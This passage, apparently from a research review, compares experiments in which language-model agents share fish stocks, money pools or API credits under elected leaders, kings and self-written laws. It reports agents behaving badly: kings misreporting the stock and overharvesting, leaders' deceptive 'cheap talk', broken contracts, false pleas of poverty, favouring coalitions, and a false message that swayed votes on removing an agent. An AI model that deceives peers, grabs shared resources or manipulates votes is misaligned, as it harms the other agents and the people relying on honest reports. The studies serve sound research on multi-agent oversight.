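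Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised social welfare (the group's total catch) by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%. Both figures compare groups with elected leaders to groups with no leader, so they combine the effect of having a leader with the effect of electing one. Both are also higher than a plain average of the paper's results. The table averages the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction.

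| Leadership | Total catch (tons) | Rounds survived, of 6 | Runs that reached the end | Equality (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 | 29% | 0.78 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 1% | 0.78 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 141 | 2.6 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 170 | 5.3 | 84% | 0.88 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 188 | 5.5 | 86% | 0.92 |
| Elected | 172 | 4.7 | 70% | 0.74 |

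On these averages, elected groups caught 43% more than leaderless ones and lasted 58% longer. Averaging the percentage gains instead gives 45% and 122%, because a few groups lasted very few rounds without a leader. For example, GPT-4.1's honest groups of 20 lasted 1 round without a leader and 5.6 with an elected one.

Leadership also helped different models in different ways. Honest Gemini groups without a leader already lasted 5.9 of the 6 rounds but caught only 114 tons. With elections, they lasted about as long and caught 213 tons, so elections helped by making them fish less cautiously.

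#### Having a leader and electing one

On average, permanent leaders raised the catch by 25% and survival time by 22% compared with having no leader. Faulkner and colleagues report that electing the leader raised the catch by a further 16.7% and survival time by a further 35.5%. But the average for permanent leaders is an odd baseline, because a quarter of them were competitive and nearly always emptied the lake in the first round. Survival time under a permanent prosocial leader was longer than the average under elected leaders in all eight combinations.

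Elections therefore seem useful mainly for avoiding a bad leader when nobody knows the candidates' values in advance. In groups with one candidate of each type, the prosocial and altruistic candidates got most of the votes, and the competitive one often got none.

Candidates who lost an election still fished, though. In one set of GPT-4o runs that allowed deception, one candidate was prosocial, two were individualistic and one was competitive. The prosocial candidate usually gets the most votes in groups like this, but only one run in ten reached the end. The competitive candidate took 24 tons a round and the individualistic ones took about 15 each, when a sustainable share was about 6.

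The same problem explains why elected groups were less equal. With honest GPT-4o agents, equality was 0.79 in elected groups and 0.97 under a permanent prosocial leader. The paper calls these figures a "Gini Index", but higher means more equal. In groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took 11.5 tons a round, while the prosocial and altruistic candidates took 4.7 each.

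It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from leadership, because the groups also differ in their members' values. A leaderless group has eight neutral agents, while in a group that elects a leader, half the agents have been given values, and some of those agents fish less whoever wins the election. A cleaner experiment would keep the same eight agents with the same values and vary only whether they had no leader, a randomly chosen one, or an elected one.

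### A ruler who can take

Borah gives one agent real power over the resource. Four copies of a model share a pool that starts at $120. What they leave doubles each round, up to $120 again, so they can take $60 a round, or $15 each. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses. The game has four versions:

- **Equals.** All four agents choose at the same time, and each can take at most $30.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
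- **King.** Three peasants choose first, with the $30 limit. The king then takes as much of the rest as it likes.
- **King who reports the stock.** The king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. They see only the announcement, which may be false.

Each of the six models in the main results played each version five times, for up to 12 rounds. The survival column below counts runs, and the next column shows the average fall in each model's survival rate.

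| Version | Runs that survived | Fall against equals | Gini of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | 27 of 30 | – | 0.01 |
| Boss | 14 of 30 | 53% | 0.05 |
| King | 7 of 30 | 77% | 0.11 |
| King who reports the stock | 4 of 30 | 87% | 0.21 |

Borah tested five more models, and across all eleven the falls are 34.5%, 72.7% and 87.3%. The harm from a boss therefore depends a lot on which models are included, but the harm from a king is large either way. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no clear difference in the two models Borah tried this on, so the agents weren't just role-playing kings and peasants.

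#### Why kings destroy their own income

An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 15/3 + 60/4 = $20, and the pool refills. If it takes all $75, it earns $25 and the game ends. A selfish king should therefore accept $20 a round until the last round, then take everything.

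In the GPT-4o run that Borah plots, the king did roughly this, taking little until a large harvest in the final round. GPT-4o-mini's kings instead destroyed the pool in the first round by taking, on average, $72.60 of the $75.60 that the peasants had left. These kings ended the game with about $25 each, and each peasant with less than $6. When GPT-4o-mini agents played as equals, each earned about $258 over the 12 rounds, roughly ten times what a king got.

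Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this. On separate questions about how much an agent could take sustainably, GPT-4o-mini answered all 50 correctly.

#### GPT-4o and GPT-5

GPT-4o survived under a king in all five runs and GPT-5 in none, although both had survived every run as equals and under a boss. GPT-5's pools lasted 3.8 rounds on average. The difference was already there in the first round:

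| First round under a king | Each peasant took | The king took | Total (sustainable: $60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $12.00 | $17.40 | $53.40 |
| GPT-5 | $15.60 | $25.80 | $72.60 |

GPT-5's peasants also contributed to the problem, taking more than a sustainable share in 64% of their decisions, compared with under 1% for GPT-4o's. Two annotators read samples of the agents' reasoning, and Borah describes the reasoning of GPT-5's peasants as defeatist, since restraint seemed futile if the king could take whatever they left. Having a king can therefore lead peasants to damage the resource before the king takes anything.

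When GPT-5's groups had a boss, the pool survived but the catches were unequal. The boss took more than a fair share in every round, while the workers nearly always stayed within theirs. The Gini was only 0.06, partly because everyone also gets an equal quarter of what is left. If the game scored only the harvest, the same catches would give a higher Gini.

#### A king who controls the count

Kings who could misreport the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds. GPT-4o's kings, the most cooperative in the ordinary king game, gave a false figure every time and were off by $17 on average. Kings from most models understated the pool, which gives the peasants a reason to take less.

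Understating the stock could in principle protect it, as a cautious quota would, but only if the king doesn't take the extra money. GPT-4o's kings took 30% of what the peasants left when everyone knew the stock, and 48% when the kings controlled the announcement. Their survival rate fell from 100% to 60%.

Across the six models, however, survival fell only from 7 of 30 runs to 4 of 30. A gap at least that large would occur about half the time if misreporting made no difference, so this is weak evidence that misreporting does extra damage. Few pools survived even without misreporting, which left little room for a decline.

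The peasants could sometimes have caught the lie, because the pool always doubles and anyone who knows what was left last round can work out what is there now. In a separate test, o4-mini spotted every false announcement, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B spotted almost none. But o4-mini's pools still collapsed after 1.2 rounds on average. The peasants had no way to punish or remove a lying king, and o4-mini's peasants took too much in 93% of their decisions.

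### The experiment with people

Borah took the design from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), an experiment with students at two American universities. *Bosses and Kings* used the same pool and payoffs as Borah, but each group played only one round, so players had no need to preserve the pool for later rounds. A group could earn between $40 and $120.

Nine groups played as equals, 8 with a boss and 19 with a king. A king lowered the group's payoff significantly, but a boss did not (p = .71). With so few groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of bosses. The peasants also left less in the pool than equals did, as GPT-5's peasants later did. Still, they left about $70 on average, and the king took about $48 of it. Those averages imply a group payoff of about $55, not far above the minimum.

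Cox and colleagues also ran a version in which the money started out as private property. Each person could pay into a common fund, which tripled the contribution, and the king could take from the fund. The possible final payoffs were the same as in the pool game, and the peasants gave up about as much. But the kings took only $0.63 of the others' contributions on average. In the pool game, they took $18.16 more than the $30 any peasant was allowed to take. People seem to feel freer to take what others have left in a common pool than what others have paid in.

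When Borah compares the models with people, he seems to misread that $18.16 as the king's whole harvest. He concludes that GPT-4o's kings, who took $17.40, were closest to human ones. On the same scale, human kings took about $48, so GPT-4o's were far more restrained. The closest of the six models was Llama-3.3-70B, at $60. The comparison is also rough because the models had eleven rounds still to come, while the students had none.

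### When a selfish leader keeps the group alive

Competitive leaders produced very bad outcomes in AgentElect, but *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) found nearly the opposite in the game Port of Mars.

Five players share a Mars settlement with a health score that starts at 100 and drops by 25 every round. Each player has ten units of time per round. Each unit spent on upkeep raises health by 1, and players spend the rest on personal goals that earn points. Random events can lower health further, and they happen more often when it is low. If health reaches zero, everybody loses. Otherwise the player with the most points wins. The game lasts nine rounds, but the players don't know that.

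All five players ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, with instructions that ranged from competitive to altruistic. Slumbers and colleagues named one player the leader but gave it no extra powers. In different versions, they told everyone who the leader was, only the leader, or everyone except the leader.

Whichever way they did it, survival tended to fall as the leader became more altruistic. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders used "cheap talk". In one example, a competitive leader told the others that the port's health came first, then privately decided to contribute as little as possible. An altruistic player already gives nearly all it can, so making it the leader adds little.

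This explanation is plausible but not well tested. A single model call generated each planning discussion, including every player's lines, so the leader wasn't persuading independent agents. The benefit of having a leader was also small at best. Averaged over the five types of leader, 83% of games survived when everyone knew who was leading and 67% survived in each of the other two variants, compared with 81% without any leader.

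Survival was not especially fair either. In the leaderless games, the most competitive player averaged 10 points and the most altruistic averaged 4, because the altruist spent its time maintaining the port.

A selfish leader can do less damage in Port of Mars than on AgentElect's lake. If a Port of Mars leader contributes nothing, the other four players still have 40 units of time between them, enough to cover the normal loss of 25, although players can also claim some cards that earn points at the port's expense. On AgentElect's lake, there is no cap on what anyone can take, and permanent competitive leaders in groups of eight took between 35 and 65 tons a round. A leader who doesn't follow its own advice can still be useful if the others follow it and can make up for the leader's share.

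### Why the results don't conflict

These studies all put one agent in charge, but of different things:

| | AgentElect's leader | Boss | King | Port of Mars leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May take more than the others may | No | No | Yes | No |
| Acts after seeing the others' choices | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has special control of information | Reports the catches | No | In one version | No |
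| Can lose the position | Every round | No | No | No |

The boss and king versions differ only in the cap, so comparing them isolates its effect. The equals and boss versions differ mostly in the order of moves. No version has a king without a cap who must choose at the same time as the peasants. If pools survived much better under that king than under the existing one, the main danger would be acting last with full knowledge; otherwise, it would be the missing cap.

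The payoffs also differ. AgentElect's agents gain only from what they catch, Borah's also gain from what everyone leaves, and a Port of Mars player gets nothing if the port fails. A researcher could test the effect of payoffs by removing only the payment for leftovers from the king game. Kings would probably take more, although many already take nearly everything.

The third factor is the chance of removal, which none of these studies has tested alone. Voters may choose better rulers, or rulers may behave better to stay in power. An experiment with three arms could separate these two effects in the king game. In the first arm, a lottery picks a king for the whole game. In the second, the agents elect a king for the whole game, which adds only the voters' choice. In the third, they vote again every three rounds, which adds the threat of removal. For that threat to matter, a king that is voted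 out would need to lose its special rights. In AgentElect, a leader that is voted out can keep catching as much as before, so it loses very little.

The candidates' values would also have to be the same in all these arms. AgentElect and Port of Mars assign values to their leaders, whereas Borah's prompts are neutral, so the assigned values may explain some of the difference between the studies.

### Limits on an overseer

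A company that appoints one agent to supervise the others can easily give it unchecked power by accident. Suppose the supervisor of five software agents draws on the same 1,000 API credits a day as they do, sees everyone's usage before it acts, and is the only one with access to the meter. It can then take its credits last, with no cap on its share, and control the record of what each agent used.

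The simplest protection is to give the supervisor no claim on the resource, as with Koster and colleagues' planner. If the supervisor needs credits to do its work, it should have a fixed allowance that counts towards the daily total. The evidence for capping what the supervisor can take is fairly good, since both people and language models did worse under a king than under a boss.

Someone other than the overseer should also be able to see the stock level. The other agents can check a reported stock by arithmetic if the pool always doubles, but not if regrowth is random, as in AgentElect. If 50 tons remain after the harvest, the next stock could be anything from 50 to 100 tons, and a leader could announce any number in that range without contradicting what the others know. AgentElect limits this by showing everyone the harvest figures in later rounds, but by then the agents have already fished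 based on the false report.

An independent meter helps little unless the other agents can act on its readings. They need a way to suspend the overseer's access or replace the overseer, and neither step can require the overseer's consent.

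## Can agents make laws that save them when there is too little for everyone?

Instead of relying on an overseer, a group can make binding laws together, as Ostrom recommends in her third principle. In AgentElect, the agents voted for a policy and then each caught as much as it liked. Rehm removed that freedom in GovSim-SelfGovern, the version of GovSim in which agents can starve. Each law there is a short computer program that the software carries out once the agents pass it, even against those who voted no.

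### From proposal to law

Each round has six steps:

1. The five agents choose their catches.
2. They discuss the lake and what rules they might need.
3. Each agent may write a law in the programming language Python, amend or repeal an existing one, or pass.
4. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the game. If the proposal breaks one of the game's limits, its author sees the error and can revise it up to twice.
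5. The agents read a one-sentence summary of each valid proposal and a list of what it would change immediately. Then they vote, and a majority is enough.
6. The software runs every enacted law again in each later round until the agents repeal it.

A law can change quite a lot:

| What a law may change | What the checker forbids |
|---|---|
| How much each agent may catch | A limit so low that the agent must starve |
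| The agents' savings and the common treasury | Creating or destroying resources, or overdrawing the treasury |
| The share of an excess catch that the group takes back | A share below 0 or above 100% |
| Who belongs to the group | Removing everyone |

A law can therefore expel an agent but cannot put it on a ration too small to live on. Unless the agents have savings, a law can lower the group's total needs only by removing members.

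Rehm ran each set-up 40 times, five times with each of eight models. In each run, one model played all five agents. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B, and none was among the strongest available when the paper came out in September 2026.

### How many agents the lake can feed

The five agents need 35 tons of fish a round, or 7 each. The group can sustainably take half of a full lake, so the lake must hold at least 70 tons to feed everyone indefinitely. There were three settings:

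| Setting | Lake's capacity | Sustainable harvest at the end | Agents this can feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 100 tons throughout | 50 tons | 7 |
| Tight | Falls from 100 to 65 tons | 32.5 tons | 4, or 5 with savings |
| Harshest | Falls from 100 to 56 tons | 28 tons | Exactly 4 |

In the tight setting, half of the lake's capacity adds up to 420 tons over the 12 rounds, exactly what five agents need. They can all survive if they save fish while the lake is still large.

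In the harshest setting, which Rehm describes as infeasible for all five agents through fishing alone, they can't survive on fish in the long run, but by the game's own formula a perfect plan could just keep them alive for 12 rounds. The lake's capacity falls from 100 tons to 85, 70 and then 56. Because the shrinking lake couldn't hold the extra fish anyway, the group can take 57.5, 50 and 42 tons in the first three rounds and still start the fourth with a full lake. That is 44.5 tons more than it needs for those rounds. From then on, a sustainable catch of 28 tons leaves it 7 tons short every round, or 63 tons over the last nine. If it has saved the early surplus and takes all 56 tons in the final round, it finishes with 9.5 tons to spare and an empty lake.

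This assumes that agents can store surplus fish, as they must in the tight setting. All 120 groups that had neither a reserve nor a single legislator lost at least one of their five agents before the end of the harshest setting.

A reserve makes the problem much easier. In one set-up, the treasury started with 100 units, which the agents could hand out only by passing a law. That is enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units per round for 14 rounds. The shortfall begins in round 4, so the reserve would last through round 17, well beyond the end of the run.

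### What the laws achieved

The table gives intact-community survival, which requires 12 rounds without starvation but allows expulsions. The last column gives the number of agents alive at the end, counted as zero if the run ended early.

| Setting | Who makes the laws | Intact-community survival | Average survivors, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | Nobody | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Abundant | Majority vote | 75.0% | 3.98 |
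| Tight | Nobody | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Tight | Majority vote | 5.0% | 0.62 |
| Harshest | Nobody | 0% | 0.45 |
| Harshest | Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Harshest | Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Harshest | Majority vote, with a reserve | 27.5% | 1.40 |
| Harshest | A single legislator | 15.0% | 0.47 |

The gain under abundance is promising but not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest setting, laws passed by ordinary majority vote saved one group in forty.

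Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, saved 11 of 40 groups. The reserve also saved 11 of 40. All 11 groups saved by extended reasoning had reduced their membership, but ten of the 11 saved by the reserve kept all five agents by redistributing the treasury, and the other removed at least one.

The groups that reasoned at length also shrank more than they would have needed to with a well-kept lake. A full lake of 56 tons can feed four members, but the 15 groups that still had someone alive in the last round averaged about 2.2. Four of those 15 had also lost members to starvation. The 13 groups that reached the last round with a reserve averaged 4.3.

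With extended reasoning, agents accepted nearly everything more often, not only hard choices. In the harshest setting they passed 62% of their proposals, compared with 24% without it, and 87% of catch limits, compared with 33%. Some of the benefit may have come from agreeing sooner on ordinary conservation.

The reserve helped only three of the eight models. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each, and the rest in none. GPT-5.4 Nano never produced a valid law, so its agents starved while the treasury was full. One group running Mistral Small 4 passed a welfare law, but the law failed to subtract the payments from the treasury. The checker missed this because no agent was poor enough to trigger a payment during the test. If an agent later became poor enough, the software would cancel the payment because it created resources out of nothing.

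A single legislator, who could enact any valid law without a vote, saved six groups, four of them running Qwen 3.5 122B. The evidence that this change helps is weaker than for the other two (p = .062, compared with .006 for reasoning and .002 for the reserve, all before correction). The legislators enacted every removal law they wrote, and the checker did not allow laws that removed the legislator. But they enacted slightly fewer laws per run than groups that voted, and only a third as many as groups that reasoned at length. Giving the legislator extended reasoning would be a fairer test of what a single legislator can do.

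### Why removal laws failed

The agents had little trouble thinking of expulsion. Across the three settings, groups using ordinary majority voting made 2,171 valid proposals:

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal, with no victim named | 4.5% | 7.1% |

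Almost none of the removal laws named an agent in their code. The laws set a condition, such as too little stock for the number of members, and the checker's test run then showed which agents would be removed. Agents often stopped supporting their own bills after seeing this result. In the harshest setting without extended reasoning, they voted for their own removal law 66% of the time when the test showed that only others would be removed, but 19% of the time when it showed that they would be removed themselves.

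Self-interest can't explain all the failures, however. If a law removes one or two of five agents, the three or four who stay have enough votes to pass it. In the harshest setting, when a bill named agents to remove, the agents it would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time, compared with 6% for those it would have removed. The agents who proposed these bills also asked for a great deal, since 91 of the 118 bills would have removed at least two agents at once.

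Only one of those 91 bills passed, and it produced the only success under ordinary voting in the harshest setting. It was described as a "fair lottery" among the agents, but its code contained no random draw. The code sorted the agents by how long they had been in the game and kept those at the top. All five had been there equally long, so the sort would have left them in their original order and saved whoever was listed first. The law removed the other four, including its author, and three of those four had voted for it.

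Four removals were needed because the law took effect only when the stock was below 28 tons. At that level, the sustainable harvest is less than 14 tons, too little for two agents. A full lake of 56 tons can feed four agents, so removing one would have been enough if the group had acted while the lake was full.

Acting early seems to help. All seven groups that first removed someone in the opening three rounds then avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that first removed someone in the second half of the game. Rehm treats this as only suggestive, because the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

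### How the ballot changes the vote

Agents passed removal laws more often when the ballot didn't name who would be removed. This was the case when a law would remove someone only under conditions the lake had not yet reached. These laws might also have passed more often because they were better written, so Rehm took one real law and changed nothing except when it would remove someone.

The law would remove any agent that could not meet its needs once the stock fell to a certain level. In one version, the stock was already below that level, and the ballot named the agent to be removed. In the other, the level was 10 tons and the stock had not yet fallen that far, so no agent would be removed yet. Agents approved the first version 8% of the time and the second 55%. When the law helped the agent instead of removing it, approval was about 60% in both versions.

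A follow-up separated the name from the delay:

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9% | 15% |
| Removal later | 33% | 55% |

The delay affected approval more than the name did. Naming the agent to be removed later mattered mainly when that agent was the voter, in which case approval fell from 54% to 15%. When it was another agent, approval fell only from 56% to 51%.

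In about two thirds of the votes on a delayed, unnamed removal, the agent mentioned the removal when giving its reasons, so confusion alone does not explain the votes. When the ballot showed the full code instead of a summary, this share rose to 80%. Approval fell for both versions, but the delayed one remained far more popular.

The experiment doesn't rule out a more charitable explanation. A removal that depends on a future crisis may never happen, so an agent could sensibly accept that risk while rejecting a certain removal. Of the 66 delayed removal laws that agents enacted across all the runs, only 24 came from groups that later removed anyone, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim. Adding a removal that is certain to happen three rounds later to the ballot could separate the two explanations.

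The popular version would also have acted too late, because with 10 tons left, the sustainable harvest is 5 tons, which is less than one agent needs.

#### The effect of one added note

In a second experiment, the law simply removed one named agent. Rehm kept the law and the state of the lake fixed and added a short note to the instructions. These are some of the approval rates:

| Added note | Own removal, harshest setting | Another agent's removal, all settings |
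|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 50% |
| Members have a duty to the community | 91% | 56% |
| Put your own survival first | 2.5% | 63% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 22.5% | 40% |
| Removal requires a proven violation and a prior warning | 14% | 22.5% |

The range from 2.5% to 91% makes it hard to say that these models have any settled willingness to sacrifice themselves. The duty note is strong because it also endorses removal and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded". But when fish were plentiful and removal would save nobody, the notes about duty and self-interest barely changed how agents voted on their own removal.

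More surprisingly, the last two rows show that agents were less willing to remove a peer after reading that removal required a fair procedure, which the proposed law did not provide, than after reading that the peer would die. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they had read, so the notes changed how they acted on the concern rather than whether they had it.

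False information can be just as effective. An automated search found a message that raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's approval of a removal from 3 of 40 ballots to 37. The message was presented as an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake was failing, that the victim had agreed to go, and that support was waiting for it.

Rules seem to shape outcomes outside this game too. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing language-model agents' trading rules, while keeping the agents and payoffs fixed, shifted outcomes about as much as large differences between model families. Whoever designs the ballot therefore has real power over the result. One safeguard that would take little compute is to test each proposed law on the current lake and on copies of the game with 40, 20 and 10 tons left, and list who would lose their place in each case.

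### Other groups that write their own rules

Few other experiments let agents both write the rules and live under them. In *NomicLaw* (2025), language models proposed rules for legal cases and voted on them, but Rehm points out that nothing carried out the rules. The agents probably wouldn't have obeyed them voluntarily. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had agents negotiate contracts and then decide whether to honour them, and the agents broke their contracts when it was convenient. Forbidding this in the prompt made it less common, but often made the deals considerably less valuable.

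In human groups, voting and enforcement seem to work best together. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, studied 40 groups that harvested a shared resource. Some could vote on conservation rules, some could enforce rules with fines, and some could do both. Having both strengthened people's own motivation to cooperate.

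Self-made rules may be weaker than rules from an outside designer but easier to adapt. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared the two in a game where six agents contributed tokens to a pool. In one arm, the agents proposed and voted on rules. In another, they had to follow the best set of rules that a search program had found beforehand after trying many. A third arm had no rules. The score combines productivity, survival and harm, and can reach about 0.60.

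| What happens to each contribution | No rules | Self-made rules | Imposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by half | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Stays the same | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Shrinks by a quarter | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The search program had developed its rules for the game in the first row, where they required agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who held back. In the last row, contributing destroys value, but the agents bound by the imposed rules kept contributing. The agents who wrote their own rules could see that the game had changed.

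Niranjani and colleagues report that none of their 30 self-governing groups proposed punishment, and suggest that such groups are reluctant to legislate against their own members. That conclusion may be too strong, because one of the self-made rules they quote is a 5% penalty for low contributions. The groups avoided only the kind of punishment that also reduces the punisher's own resources. They had a practical reason to avoid it, since an overseer eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds. Rehm's agents were willing to propose sanctions, and more than a fifth of their bills would have removed someone, but they balked at passing them.

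*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where laws also had force. Ten agents lived there for 15 days, and a 70% vote could add rules, allocate resources or delete an agent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran every agent, they voted on 58 proposals, cast 98% of their votes in favour, and all survived. Gemini 3 Flash's agents also all survived, despite constant violence and arson, so orderly law-making was not necessary for survival. Grok 4.1 Fast's agents all died within four days, and GPT-5-mini's all died without ever casting a vote. But Akkil and colleagues did not run any of these models with law-making switched off, so it is unclear how much the laws affected survival. The figures also come from one representative run for each town.

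### Is it fair to survive by expelling someone?

Suppose the lake's capacity has shrunk to 56 tons, the lake is full, and the group has no reserve. If all five agents stay and take 7 tons each per round, the stock falls to 42 tons and then to 14, enough to feed only two of them. If one leaves at the start, the other four can live on the lake indefinitely. By staying, the fifth would gain only two more rounds of food. Refusing to expel anyone looks like levelling down, because four agents starve and the fifth is hardly better off.

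That is a strong argument when the shortage is this severe, but the group asks one member to bear the whole burden of a shortage that no one member caused. The members who stay also gain from each departure, because four agents can take 7 tons each from a harvest of 28, while two can take 14 each. They therefore have a reason to expel more members than the shortage requires.

The vote offers little protection if some members act together. A company that runs three of five agents has a majority and could expel the other two. Rehm's agents had no owners, so the experiment can't show how likely this is. But agents can form such alliances without a law. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), coding agents bargained for time on one shared machine while working to separate deadlines. The agents developed informal rules and sometimes kept a promise when breaking it would have benefited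 them. Some also formed coalitions that gave time to a favoured partner over others with similar needs.

Expelling an agent is easier to justify when it has taken too much, but even then it may be the wrong remedy. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, added a greedy outsider to a fishing game. Letting a majority return the outsider's catch to the lake made groups do 2.7 to 4.3 times better. Ejecting the outsider worked less well, probably because it doesn't bring back the fish. If an outsider takes 30 tons from a full lake on top of the fishers' 50, the lake regrows to only 40 tons, whether or not the group then ejects the outsider. Putting the 30 tons back lets it refill to 100. Restitution can't help when everyone has taken only what they need and there still isn't enough.

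#### Rationing, reserves and lotteries

Equal rationing, the obvious alternative, would kill every agent in this game. Sharing 28 tons among five gives each 5.6 tons, slightly less than it needs to survive. The checker would reject such a law anyway. Outside the game, rationing is often the best answer. A software agent that gets 80% of its usual API credits finishes its work late but survives. The group could also suspend each of five agents for one day in five. A shortage therefore forces agents out only if they have a hard minimum, and a designer who can remove that minimum should probably do so first.

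A reserve can keep everyone alive through a temporary shortage, but in a permanent one it only postpones the decision about who goes without. The treasury of 100 units would run out in round 18, and the group would again have five members and food for four. The groups were also given their reserve. In the harshest setting, a group that had to build its own could save at most 44.5 tons in the first three rounds, even if it started immediately, and that would cover the shortfall for six rounds.

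Redistribution requires accurate information about who is poor. In the otherwise peaceful Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none when it still had some. A law in GovSim-SelfGovern can be based on every agent's actual savings, so it doesn't have to rely on what agents claim. Where accounts are private, someone has to verify those claims.

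If one of five agents must leave, a lottery at least spreads the risk equally. Each agent has an 80% chance of staying in a group that can feed itself, compared with almost no chance of lasting if all five remain, so even a selfish agent should vote for the lottery. Agents also gain no advantage from long membership, a place at the top of a list or a friend in the majority. The lottery doesn't help the loser, but a group with a treasury could pay them compensation, much as owners who left the Bering Sea crab fisheries could sell their quota.

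A law that removes one agent at random would need to check first that more than four remain. Enacted laws run again every round, so without that check the law would remove another agent the next time. The test run could also mislead voters, because if the software made a fresh draw after the vote, it might remove a different agent from the one named on the ballot.

The agents could avoid both problems by passing the law while fish are plentiful and tying it to the lake's capacity instead of its stock. Five agents need a capacity of 70 tons, so the law could remove one agent by lottery as soon as capacity falls below that. In the harshest setting this would happen in round 4, when a well-managed lake is still full and removing one agent is enough. A ballot that named no victim would then be accurate, because nobody would know who would lose the lottery. Rehm did not test such a law. The 55%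 approval for a delayed removal is mildly encouraging, but in that experiment a careful voter could already work out which agent was most at risk.
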